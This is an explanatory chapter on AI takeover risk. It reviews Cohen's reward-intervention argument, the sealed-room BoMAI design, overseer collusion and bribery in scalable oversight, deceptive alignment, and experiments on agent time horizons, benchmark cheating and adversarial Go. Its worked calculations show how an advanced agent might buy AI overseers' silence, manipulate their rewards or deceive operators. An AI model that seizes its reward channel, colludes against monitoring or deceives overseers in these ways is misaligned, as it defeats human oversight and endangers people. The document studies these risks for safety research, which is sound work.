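An ordinary program can help the agent at machine speed, and nobody can bribe it to inform on the agent. But the agent needs permission to run code, a computer whose owner won't notice or object, and usually a network connection. Developers can remove these conditions by isolating the agent's machine, allowing only approved programs, and accounting for all the computing power they pay for. An agent that could persuade a person to rent a server would get around these limits, so blocking one type of helper does little if another can replace it.

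An agent wouldn't have to worry about the loyalty of a simple script that copies files every night, but the script couldn't handle surprises. In a long contest with people who fight back, the agent would want helpers that can plan. Cohen imagines an advanced agent creating such a helper as part of a bargain with its overseers, which the next section covers. Whether the agent could trust a helper with its own reward is a separate question, and the answer given here is an inference from Cohen's assumptions, not one of his results.

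Suppose the helper also maximises reward over a long horizon, and the agent gives it a reward of 1 whenever the agent's camera sees a 1. This reward reaches the helper through physical equipment, so the helper can form a proximal model, test it, and conclude that it would get more reward by seizing that equipment. The agent now has the same problem as the people who pointed a camera at the magic box. Recruiting an exact copy of itself doesn't solve this, because the copy maximises the reward that reaches its own machine rather than the number the original's camera sees.

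The agent could make the helper too weak or too myopic to rebel, but such a helper would be less useful. It could also build one that doesn't maximise reward at all, and if it plans far better than people do, it might manage this even if its own designers could not. Until the agent is sure of success, though, the helper's possible disloyalty is another way the plan could fail. If a plan has a 0.95 probability of working with a loyal helper, and the helper has a 0.9 probability of being loyal, the chance of success is about 0.86, which is too low for the well-rewarded agent. Such distrust might deter an attempt, but a failed attempt could still be dangerous, since a disloyal helper could threaten people as much as the agent that built it.

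### The boxed myopic agent

Developers could try to block every route to a helper, or they could make helpers useless to the agent. Cohen and colleagues chose the second approach for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent counts only the reward from the current episode. The episode ends when the operator who shares its sealed room presses the button to leave, or when a time limit is reached. If the operator leaves early, the agent receives 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

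If an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60, the agent loses up to 40 units of reward, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room and no reason to send the operator out on an errand.

Cohen and colleagues also sketch how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, from the inside out, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, another concrete box and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but not touch the machine, and types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. They consider this a smaller occupational risk than a coal miner's. The hardest problem is the solid support that holds up the glass box, because vibrations could carry a message through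 it. They propose to damp the vibrations and mask the rest with noise, and they think a large company could afford the room.

A causal diagram shows why the agent should have no use for a helper. Its actions in episode $i$ can affect rewards along two routes:

$$\text{action}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{reward}_i$$

$$\text{action}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room}_{i+1} \to \text{reward}_{i+1}$$

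The agent's objective includes only $\text{reward}_i$, and its actions can affect that reward only through events inside the room. The agent can still recruit one helper, the operator, but the design removes its reason to do so.

### A process that starts after the operator leaves

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The diagram describes the real situation, but the agent acts on its world-model, which might be wrong. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and somebody could change that cell later. The agent might consider whether it could trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that leads someone to tamper with the cell.

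The two hypotheses resemble the distal and proximal models. Under the first, the reward is the number the operator enters, and under the second, it is the number the computer has stored. Both give the same reward for every past episode as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second hypothesis would want a helper after all, since actions outside the room could still change a reward it counts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't by itself guarantee reassuring behaviour.

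### A prior that penalises memory

Their solution is to change the agent's prior, meaning the weights that it gives to world-models before it has any experience. Each world-model is a program with two working memories. One has a fixed number of cells, $\ell$, and is the only one the program can write to during an episode. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for every cell of the limited memory:

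$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}$$

A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode needs the limited memory only for the room, because it can compute outside events after the episode ends. A model in which this episode's reward depends on what the operator later does outside must compute those events before it outputs the reward, which takes extra memory cells. If it needs twenty more cells and $\beta$ is one half, its starting weight is about a millionth of the first model's. If $\beta$ is one tenth, its starting weight is smaller by a factor of $10^{20}$.

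A program could also hide information in its internal states instead of its memory cells. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of the work, therefore count both. For a program with $S$ internal states, the space is $\ell + \log_2 S$, so doubling the number of states costs as much as adding a cell. The full prior is

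$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}$$

where $N_S$ is the number of possible programs with $S$ states. Dividing by $S^2 N_S$ favours simple programs and stops the huge number of complicated ones from dominating the total.

### The assumption and the theorem

The main result is about benign world-models, which are those whose predicted reward matches some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in the current episode can't influence through the outside world. The number the operator enters is such a feature, but the number in the memory cell after the operator has gone home is not.

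The Space Requirements assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than a perfectly accurate model of the agent's true situation. The intuition is that simulating the room and the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone. Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model}\right] = 1$$

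The proof relies on the agent planning with its single most probable model, whereas AIXI averages over many. With probability 1, that model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. If $\beta$ is small enough, it also very probably ends up using no more space than the true model. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than the true model, so in that case the agent's model must be benign.

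The step about space treats all the larger models as one combined rival to the true model. The evidence can mislead the agent for a while, but the probability that it repeatedly favours a false rival by a factor of $c$ or more is at most $1/c$. Reducing $\beta$ gives the true model a head start. If that head start is more than a factor of 1,000, the larger models have at most a one in 1,000 chance of repeatedly overtaking it.

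The Space Requirements assumption is plausible but unproven. A nearly perfect model might save some cells by simplifying the room and use them to roughly model the outside world. The assumption is that this becomes impossible once the permitted error is small enough. To look for evidence, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard of programs for ten simulated control tasks and took the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each. Larger tasks generally needed wider networks, with widths running from 8 to 1,600. But two tasks of the same size, each described by 24 numbers, needed widths of 400 and 1,600, so size was not the only factor. The comparison also didn't test whether adding an outside world to the same room takes more memory. Cohen and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't settle the matter and that they mainly wanted to show the assumption could be tested.

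### Before the guarantee applies

The theorem gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. A small $\beta$ may also make the agent take longer to become safe, because the penalty applies to the true model too. Suppose $\beta$ is 1/1,024 and the true model needs a million more cells than a crude one. The true model then starts out behind by a factor of $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$, and the crude model has to make a great many bad predictions before the true one overtakes it. The Space Requirements assumption covers only accurate models, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous crude model.

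Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn quickly in this early period that its reward stops when the door opens, especially if a human mentor demonstrates it. They expect the agent to need much longer to learn enough about the outside world to form an elaborate plan, since it never observes that world directly.

Cohen also invited objections on an internet forum, and his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* lists comments that won prizes. Wei Dai received $120 for pointing out that a short program might simulate aliens who predict the agent's observations accurately. The agent would then plan with predictions from beings who might have their own aims, and who could use those predictions to steer it before the theorem's guarantee takes effect.

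### What the design does not provide

No computer can run this agent, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable". The proofs require the true environment to be among its hypotheses, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, a simple but impractical method for perfect play in games like chess, which came before the practical program AlphaZero. They hope developers can add the room and the short horizon to future systems that computers can run, but the theorem doesn't cover such systems.

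The agent could also deceive the operator under this design, because it gets reward for convincing answers, whether or not they are true. Cohen considers this much less serious than a takeover, since developers could notice the problem and keep adjusting the system until it worked. For example, a team could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next.

Two variants in the 2021 paper are meant to reward truthful answers. In one, two agents debate a question in the same room, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. In the other, the agent gives the operator information and earns a score based on how well the operator then predicts real events. If the operator gives a 90% probability to an event that happens, the score is $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$, compared with $-0.69$ for a probability of 50%. The agent could raise its score by causing the event,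 so the design makes it treat the record of outcomes as something its actions can't affect.

An agent could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since only the operator could carry it out. That reply addresses open blackmail, but not the case where the operator leaves with a persuasive but badly flawed plan and acts on it. The agent would have no reason to seek or prevent the resulting harm.

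The room would also slow down any economic use. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that the agent can create value only through what the operator understands, because it can't act on the world directly. If it proposes a drug, the operator has to reward the proposal before anyone has tried the drug on a patient. A later operator can type in the trial results, and the agent can learn from them, but it will still maximise how good its next proposal looks inside the room. A company that connects its agent to laboratories and the internet can reward results instead, and can act on thousands of answers before the operator in the room has opened the door.

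## If other capable agents are watching

The agent's takeover could be less likely to succeed if people appointed other AI systems to watch it, or if another developer's agent competed with it for the same machines and energy. Cohen argues that neither would protect people for long, because agents that maximise reward have more to gain from one another than from their designers. For years, the theory behind his argument could not describe how two universal agents would interact.

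### Agents that cannot imagine their equals

AIXI treats everything outside itself, including people and other machines, as one computable environment. That environment can include an opponent that runs on an ordinary computer, but not another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and never suspects that the game is simulating the player.

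AIXI lacks what game theorists call a grain of truth. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the rules of an endlessly repeated game but not each other's strategies. The players learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The condition is circular because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, who must themselves have given that strategy some probability from the start.

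Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example in which a short list works. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each player always does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect for ever". The best reply to any mixture of these is another strategy of the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on the list. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since an agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

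Two programs cannot predict each other by each running the other, because neither would finish. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a hypothetical device, called an oracle, that avoids this problem. A program can query the oracle about whether some program will output 1 with a probability greater than $p$, even if that program also queries the oracle. The hard case is a program that queries which of its own two outputs is more likely and then produces the other. The oracle then picks its answer at random, with equal probability. This makes the program's two outputs equally likely, so neither answer is false.

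With this oracle, Leike and colleagues built a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best replies of agents that consider the whole class. A universal agent that considers this class can anticipate meeting agents as capable as itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and solved it. No program can act as the oracle exactly, but one can approximate it with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although the program can never tell when they have settled.

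Agents that do not know which game they are playing can still get stuck in poor strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, although either player could win every round by adapting. Neither adapts, because each started out nearly certain that breaking its habit would bring zero reward forever. Agents can avoid this problem by using Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. Wyeth and colleagues show that such agents approach equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know at first that other agents exist.

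These theorems concern the long run, but a takeover happens at most once, so the agents get no practice. The theorems also assume unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement. Most importantly for oversight, the theorems do not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. The trap in matching pennies could even be useful. If developers could make an overseer nearly certain that failing to report would bring zero reward for ever, it would keep reporting as long as it never tested that belief.

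### Cohen's three cases

On Hear This Idea, Cohen said that overseers no more advanced than people would not matter strategically. Useful overseers would have to be more capable than that, and if they also maximise reward over a long horizon, the first four assumptions of his argument apply to them. They would then intervene in their own reward unless they were unable to.

The more advanced agent can provide that ability. Cohen imagines it offering to run code that creates a helper, which will take over the world and give every overseer maximal reward forever. He thinks this involves no complicated game theory and needs little communication, because the advanced agent does all the work while the overseers only have to stay silent.

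Speaking to the Center for AI Policy, Cohen applied this to scalable oversight, in which weaker systems supervise somewhat stronger ones, in enough steps that no overseer has to judge a system far more capable than itself. He thinks the chain fails once any agent in it can escape human control, since that agent can set the reward of all its overseers to the maximum. He said a more powerful agent "can always offer" an overseer "more than we can".

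Cohen also considered two equally advanced agents, neither of which can gain a decisive advantage. He expects them to cooperate in securing both rewards and to exclude people. Securing the second reward takes little extra effort, because a system that deflects comets protects both agents' cameras, while either agent could lose everything in a conflict.

The upper limit on reward makes it plausible that the agents would share control rather than fight. Suppose each agent has a 0.999 chance of keeping maximal reward if they share control, and a 0.5 chance of winning a war. Sharing is then far better than war, and a surprise attack would need a success rate above 0.999 to be worthwhile, because even a complete victory can't raise the reward above 1. Two agents that each wanted as much territory as possible would have more to gain from fighting.

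One of the hosts suggested building a second agent whose goal is to thwart the first. Cohen called this very unstable, because one agent would try to set the reward to 1 and the other to 0, and he sees nothing that gives the defending agent an advantage. He compared them to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court while everyone else hopes the balls collide above the basket every time, though he admitted he had no real justification for the comparison. If the defending agent has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about an even chance of failing within 69 years.

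The comparison leaves out the people, who can switch off whichever agent they stop trusting. If a guard exposed a plot, people would help it against the other agent, and one exposure might end the contest. But people would then depend on the guard, which is also a capable agent whose reward arrives through physical equipment. Unless its designers had solved the problem of reward intervention for the guard, the guard might intervene instead.

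### Ten overseers and one offer

Cohen describes the weaker overseers' choice as a simple yes or no, but each overseer's best answer depends on what the others do. Suppose ten overseers receive the offer, and one report is enough to stop the takeover. An overseer that reports gets 0.9 per step. One that stays silent gets 1 if the takeover succeeds and 0 if it fails. If all ten stay silent, the takeover succeeds with a probability of 0.99. An overseer that trusts each of the other nine to stay silent with a probability $s$, independently, values its own silence at

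$$V_{\text{silent}} = 0.99 \times s^{9}$$

| Trust in each other overseer | Value of silence | Value of reporting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.9 | Silence |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.9 | Silence |
| 0.98 | 0.825 | 0.9 | Reporting |
| 0.95 | 0.624 | 0.9 | Reporting |

The two choices are equally good when $s$ is about 0.9895, so a loss of one percentage point in trust is enough to make a conspirator inform.

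Universal silence and universal reporting are both stable. Silence is the best choice if everyone else is sure to stay silent, but it is worth nothing if anyone else is sure to report, and then everyone should report. What an overseer thinks the others believe also matters. If it thinks they trust each other at only 0.98, it can work out that they will report. An overseer with no idea what the others will do might consider every number of silent colleagues, from none to nine, equally likely. The probability that all nine stay silent is then only 0.1, and silence is worth 0.099.

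People can influence whether overseers report a plan. At a trust of 0.99, adding an eleventh overseer reduces the value of silence to 0.895, so reporting is the better choice. Requiring two reports before people act has the opposite effect. An overseer with a trust of 0.98 then values silence at 0.977, because the plan can still succeed if one overseer reports it. A rule meant to prevent false alarms could therefore make it worthwhile for overseers to keep their bargain of silence.

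The overseer's choice also depends on the reward for reporting. If that reward is only 0.5, a trust of 0.93 is enough to keep the overseer silent. If it is at least 0.99, the agent's offer gives the overseer no advantage. People can enter a 1 as easily as the agent can, so Cohen's remark about the agent always offering more can't refer to the size of the number. But the agent can offer security, while people may retire the overseer. An overseer that expects to be retired halfway through its horizon values reporting at only 0.45, so a trust of 0.916 is enough to keep it silent. People also have to check the reports, because an overseer that earns a high reward for any report will accuse harmless agents.

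The offer also depends on the agent's ability. If the takeover has less than a 0.9 chance of success even when everyone stays silent, no amount of trust makes silence worthwhile. Cohen's case is about an extremely advanced agent, for which this chance is close to 1. The experiments described later address whether today's models report a peer that cheats.

### What could break the bargain

The calculation assumes that the agent keeps its promise. After a takeover, courts, customers and the weaker overseers can't punish it for breaking its word. If an overseer has 99% trust in each colleague, it has to be more than 99.5% sure that the agent will keep its promise. Even with perfect trust in its colleagues, it has to be about 91% sure.

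AI overseers have the same reason as human helpers to doubt the agent, since it could use the electricity that runs their computers for itself. It may also see them as a threat, so it might well switch them off even if they helped it. Two equally powerful agents are in a better position, because each can harm the other for breaking their agreement, but this protects them only while they remain equal.

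The code in Cohen's offer might let the overseers accept it without trusting the agent, if they could read the helper's program and confirm that it would look after their rewards. But they would have to check a program written by something much more capable than they are, and they could miss a trap in it. The agent could help by writing a simple program with a proof that the overseers can check, though a program that has to defend itself against the whole world may not be simple.

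How far ahead an overseer looks also affects whether it reports the agent. Suppose an overseer counts only the next ten steps, receives a reward of 0.8 per step for routine work, and gets 0.9 per step after a correct report. Rewards promised after a takeover that needs a hundred steps can't influence its choice, so it compares 9 with 8 and reports. But if the agent can reach the overseer's reward channel and set the reward to 1 immediately, the overseer gets 10 by staying silent. A short horizon therefore protects against distant promises but makes an overseer easier to sway with immediate rewards, so designers would need to isolate the overseer's reward channel as well.

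The agent might not need the overseer's agreement. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) points out that agents may have reason to manipulate one another's rewards. In his example, two people each have an AI assistant that learns what its owner wants by watching them. The assistants make two types of vaccine, and the owners prefer different proportions. One assistant can poison the other's owner, who then gives no feedback, and this changes what the other assistant learns to make. An agent that could manipulate an overseer's rewards in a similar way might teach it to value keeping quiet.

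Ward proposed that each assistant start by assuming that all people want similar things. The assistant could then learn about its own owner's wishes from the other owner's choices, so it would rather observe those choices than interfere with them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is temporary at best, because the choices stop being useful once the assistant has learned all it can from them. Ward agreed that this was a problem.

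Ward also proves that a target's behaviour reveals nothing about its preferences if a manipulator can make it behave in any way and doesn't care which target behaves in which way. Observers can lose this information even without manipulation, if they don't know whether manipulation is taking place. People who suspect that an agent can influence its overseers therefore can't treat the absence of reports as evidence of safety.

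### Copies and varied systems

The overseers in the example decide independently, but ten copies of one model probably would not. If there is a 0.98 chance that the other nine all stay silent together, silence is worth 0.970 instead of 0.825. Copies can therefore keep the bargain with much less trust.

Copies might also reason differently. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. Under standard game theory, both should defect, because neither choice causes the other. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to extend AIXI so that it predicts its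 own actions. They show that its preference for short programs favours worlds with similar agents, because one program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two different ones.

An overseer that reasons like this and knows that its nine colleagues are copies will expect them to match its choice, whether it stays silent or reports. It will therefore value silence at 0.99 and reporting at 0.9, and accept the offer without any promise from the others. This applies the theory to Cohen's case, and Meulemans and colleagues themselves present such cooperation mostly as a benefit.

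Overseers of different kinds are harder to bring into a conspiracy. Suppose one of the ten overseers comes from another developer. Each of the nine copies puts the probability that the other eight all stay silent at 0.99, but the probability that the outsider does at only 0.9. Silence is then worth $0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.88$ to each copy, so all nine do better to report, even if the outsider would have stayed silent.

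Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, builds a broader case on such differences. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, not a single agent with its own goals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from his section on collusion, asks when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. Its answer concerns systems that only answer questions and that people can vary and keep apart. The essay concludes that because people can readily prevent such systems from colluding, they can use superintelligent systems to work on AI safety itself.

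Some tasks leave little room for collusion. A program that searches for the solution to a mathematical problem can ask an untrusted AI where to look next and use simple code to check each result. Bad advice makes the search slower but can't make a wrong answer pass the check. This works only when the answer can be checked, which isn't the case when deciding whether an agent is planning a takeover.

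Critics reply that twenty superintelligences would not keep betraying one another if they would all do better by cooperating, even in an arrangement designed to make them do so. The systems might predict each other's choices and cooperate with any system likely to do the same, or find a method that no person has thought of. Defenders of Drexler's view want something closer to a theorem, with stated assumptions, before people give up on a promising approach. The critics don't expect a proof, because some possible sets of superintelligences would cooperate and others would not. A middle position is that collusion can be made very unlikely in a large, carefully designed group, but that two very capable systems that can interact freely would almost certainly collude.

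The overseer example supports part of each view. As the critics say, all ten do better if all stay silent, but this requires almost complete trust, and differences between them make that harder. Reflective oracles show that ideal agents could predict one another consistently, but those agents share an oracle and have unlimited computing power. Systems from competing companies have neither, though they could learn about each other by communicating or reading each other's code. Preventing this is therefore as important as variety among the systems. The section on incidents describes what a large group of agents did in July 2026 when they found a way to communicate.

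### Overseers that imitate people

Cohen's offer would not appeal to an overseer that doesn't maximise reward. He told the Center for AI Policy that scalable oversight would be completely different with imitation learners. Imitations of people overseeing other imitations would amount to an organisation of humans, and he thinks developers should build such a system.

The organisation would not have to be very vigilant. If each of ten independent imitators has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting a plot, the probability that none of them reports it is 0.82. That is too low for the well-rewarded agent, which needs more than 0.9. But imitators of people could be fooled, threatened or persuaded, just as people can, and ten copies of one imitator might all miss the same thing.

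The proposal also requires the imitators themselves to be safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that they probably are. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An advanced imitation learner should imitate people well, and a system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter therefore ask for careful arguments from anyone who expects otherwise, and they reply to six such arguments.

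Several of these arguments involve a part of the system that develops goals of its own. In one, which Cohen and Hutter take from Yudkowsky, a good predictor must choose what to pay attention to, and the part that makes these choices might seek control of the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A model that covers only this calculation explains all the part's experience, and is much simpler than one in which its choices affect the Earth. The chess program ignores the proximal model for a similar reason. The larger model would add complexity even if the system already knew a great deal about the Earth, because the system would still need rules for how actions it never took would have changed the world.

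Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that a planner only produces a plan. If the planner works out which emails a person would send to get some computers built, nothing in the imitator sends them. The imitator also needs to plan only as well as a human, and human planning is often rather lazy.

Deceptive alignment, an idea from Hubinger and colleagues, is the possibility that part of a system has its own goal, imitates people during training so that training won't change it, and acts on its goal once the system is deployed. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would form the belief it needs, that its world continues after the next training update, because nothing in its task requires that belief. They also doubt that it could protect itself from training. Another part of the system has to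 work out what a person would do, and during training the deceptive part only approves the result. They write that a rock could do that job, so training should gradually replace the deceptive part with something simpler or more useful. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how future systems are built.

Their other replies are shorter:

- David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn to do a task optimally because "optimal" is a simpler idea than "as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that no action in the training data is optimal in the sense of taking over the world first, so a capable imitator can easily tell the difference.
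- Gwern Branwen's fiction has a system that comes to believe it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would not write a working plan.
- Paul Christiano described simulated beings who feed the predictor accurate data until a well-timed "mistake" serves their interests, much as in Wei Dai's objection to the boxed agent. They answer that a model containing such beings is more complicated than one that produces the same data without them.

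These replies are strongest for a system that imitates people accurately in the situation it faces. An imitator trained on few comparable situations might behave in ways that no person would, though it would have no particular reason to plan a takeover. Cohen also told the Center for AI Policy that an imitator may need far more ability than its behaviour reveals. Someone might retrain it to use that ability for another objective.

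### Tying an agent to an imitator

Developers do retrain imitators. When they apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which only predicts human text. The hope is that the result will combine the skill of a reward-maximiser with the safety of an imitator. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

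$$D = \sum_a \pi(a)\, \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the retrained agent takes action $a$, and $b(a)$ is the probability that the original model gives to it. If the original model gives an action no chance at all, the penalty for taking it is infinite.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this restraint is unreliable for an advanced agent. They prove this for cases where the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, meaning that it weighs many hypotheses about what the person would do. The proof uses algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind AIXI's preference for short programs. They also retrained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice, although they considered the systems of the time too weak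 to fail in exactly the way it describes.

A penalty for departing from a trusted person's behavior is weaker when that behavior is predicted rather than known exactly. Suppose an overseer receives Cohen's offer, which the trusted person would never accept. With exact knowledge of that person, the penalty for accepting would be infinite. But a predictor with no examples of such an offer can't rule out acceptance, and might give it a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty for always accepting is then $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. If one unit of penalty cancels one unit of reward and the agent gains 0.1 per step by accepting, the gains offset the penalty in about 70 steps. Even a probability of one in $10^{30}$ delays this only to about 700 steps. A long-term planner could therefore accept the bribe and still stay fairly close, by this measure, to a model of somebody who would refuse it.

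Designers can increase the weight of the penalty or set a strict limit on $D$, but this also restricts what the agent can usefully do beyond imitation. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would then have to avoid any action the trusted person might not take, so uncertainty about the person would count against an action instead of reducing its penalty.

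## What controlled experiments on AI systems show

The calculations so far used invented numbers for the chance that a plan succeeds, that a helper talks or that an overseer stays silent. Researchers have measured comparable quantities in real AI systems, mostly language models acting as agents that write code and use software tools. The experiments test parts of the four premises separately, usually on tasks that would take a person minutes or hours. None of them has an agent compete with people for lasting control of its reward.

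### How long a task an agent can finish

A common measure of an agent's competence is its time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. This doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans, so an agent that cares only about the next hour could still do in that hour what takes a person a week.

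According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

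Cheating makes the measurement even harder. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust.

By November, AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure, according to METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. It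 also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Agents do worse on ordinary work than on the benchmarks, but they are improving quickly. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working alone on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's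 agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations had predicted.

A 50% success rate is also far below what the well-rewarded agent in the earlier example needs. As a rough model, suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every hour's worth of work. If its 50% time horizon is $H$, it completes a task of length $L$ with probability

$$P = 2^{-L/H}$$

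An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 90% chance of finishing a task only if the task would take a person no more than about 1.8 hours. To have a 90% chance with a plan that would take a person a working year of 2,000 hours, it would need a 50% horizon of about 13,000 hours. The poorly rewarded agent, whose threshold is 0.5, could start that plan once its 50% horizon reached 2,000 hours. This model may be too pessimistic about long plans because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. It may also be too optimistic, because nobody tries to stop the agent in METR's tasks.

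### Superhuman players with a blind spot

Experiments with the board game Go test Cohen's claim that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one in any winnable contest. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any person. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

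The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The same trick worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions like those in the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

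These results show that a player who is much better overall can still lose to a weaker one. They are less reassuring about takeover, because the attackers had something close to what Ismail calls Access. The attackers could play against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked until something worked. Developers can't practise like this against an agent that recognises a rehearsal. An agent might also be the attacker. If its overseers are neural networks with blind spots like KataGo's, and it can practise on copies of them, it may not need to be cleverer than they are to defeat them.

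### People who act on a model's advice

Whether AI can recruit people depends partly on how persuasive it is. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on a closely related question. Participants earned money for correct answers in an online quiz. During the quiz, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried by text to steer them, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding.

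Participants followed the model's advice about eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice. The model was more persuasive whether it argued for right or wrong answers, so people it steered towards wrong answers lost money by listening to it. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the human persuaders were ordinary online participants with no training in persuasion. But the model was old by 2026 standards, and later ones may be more persuasive.

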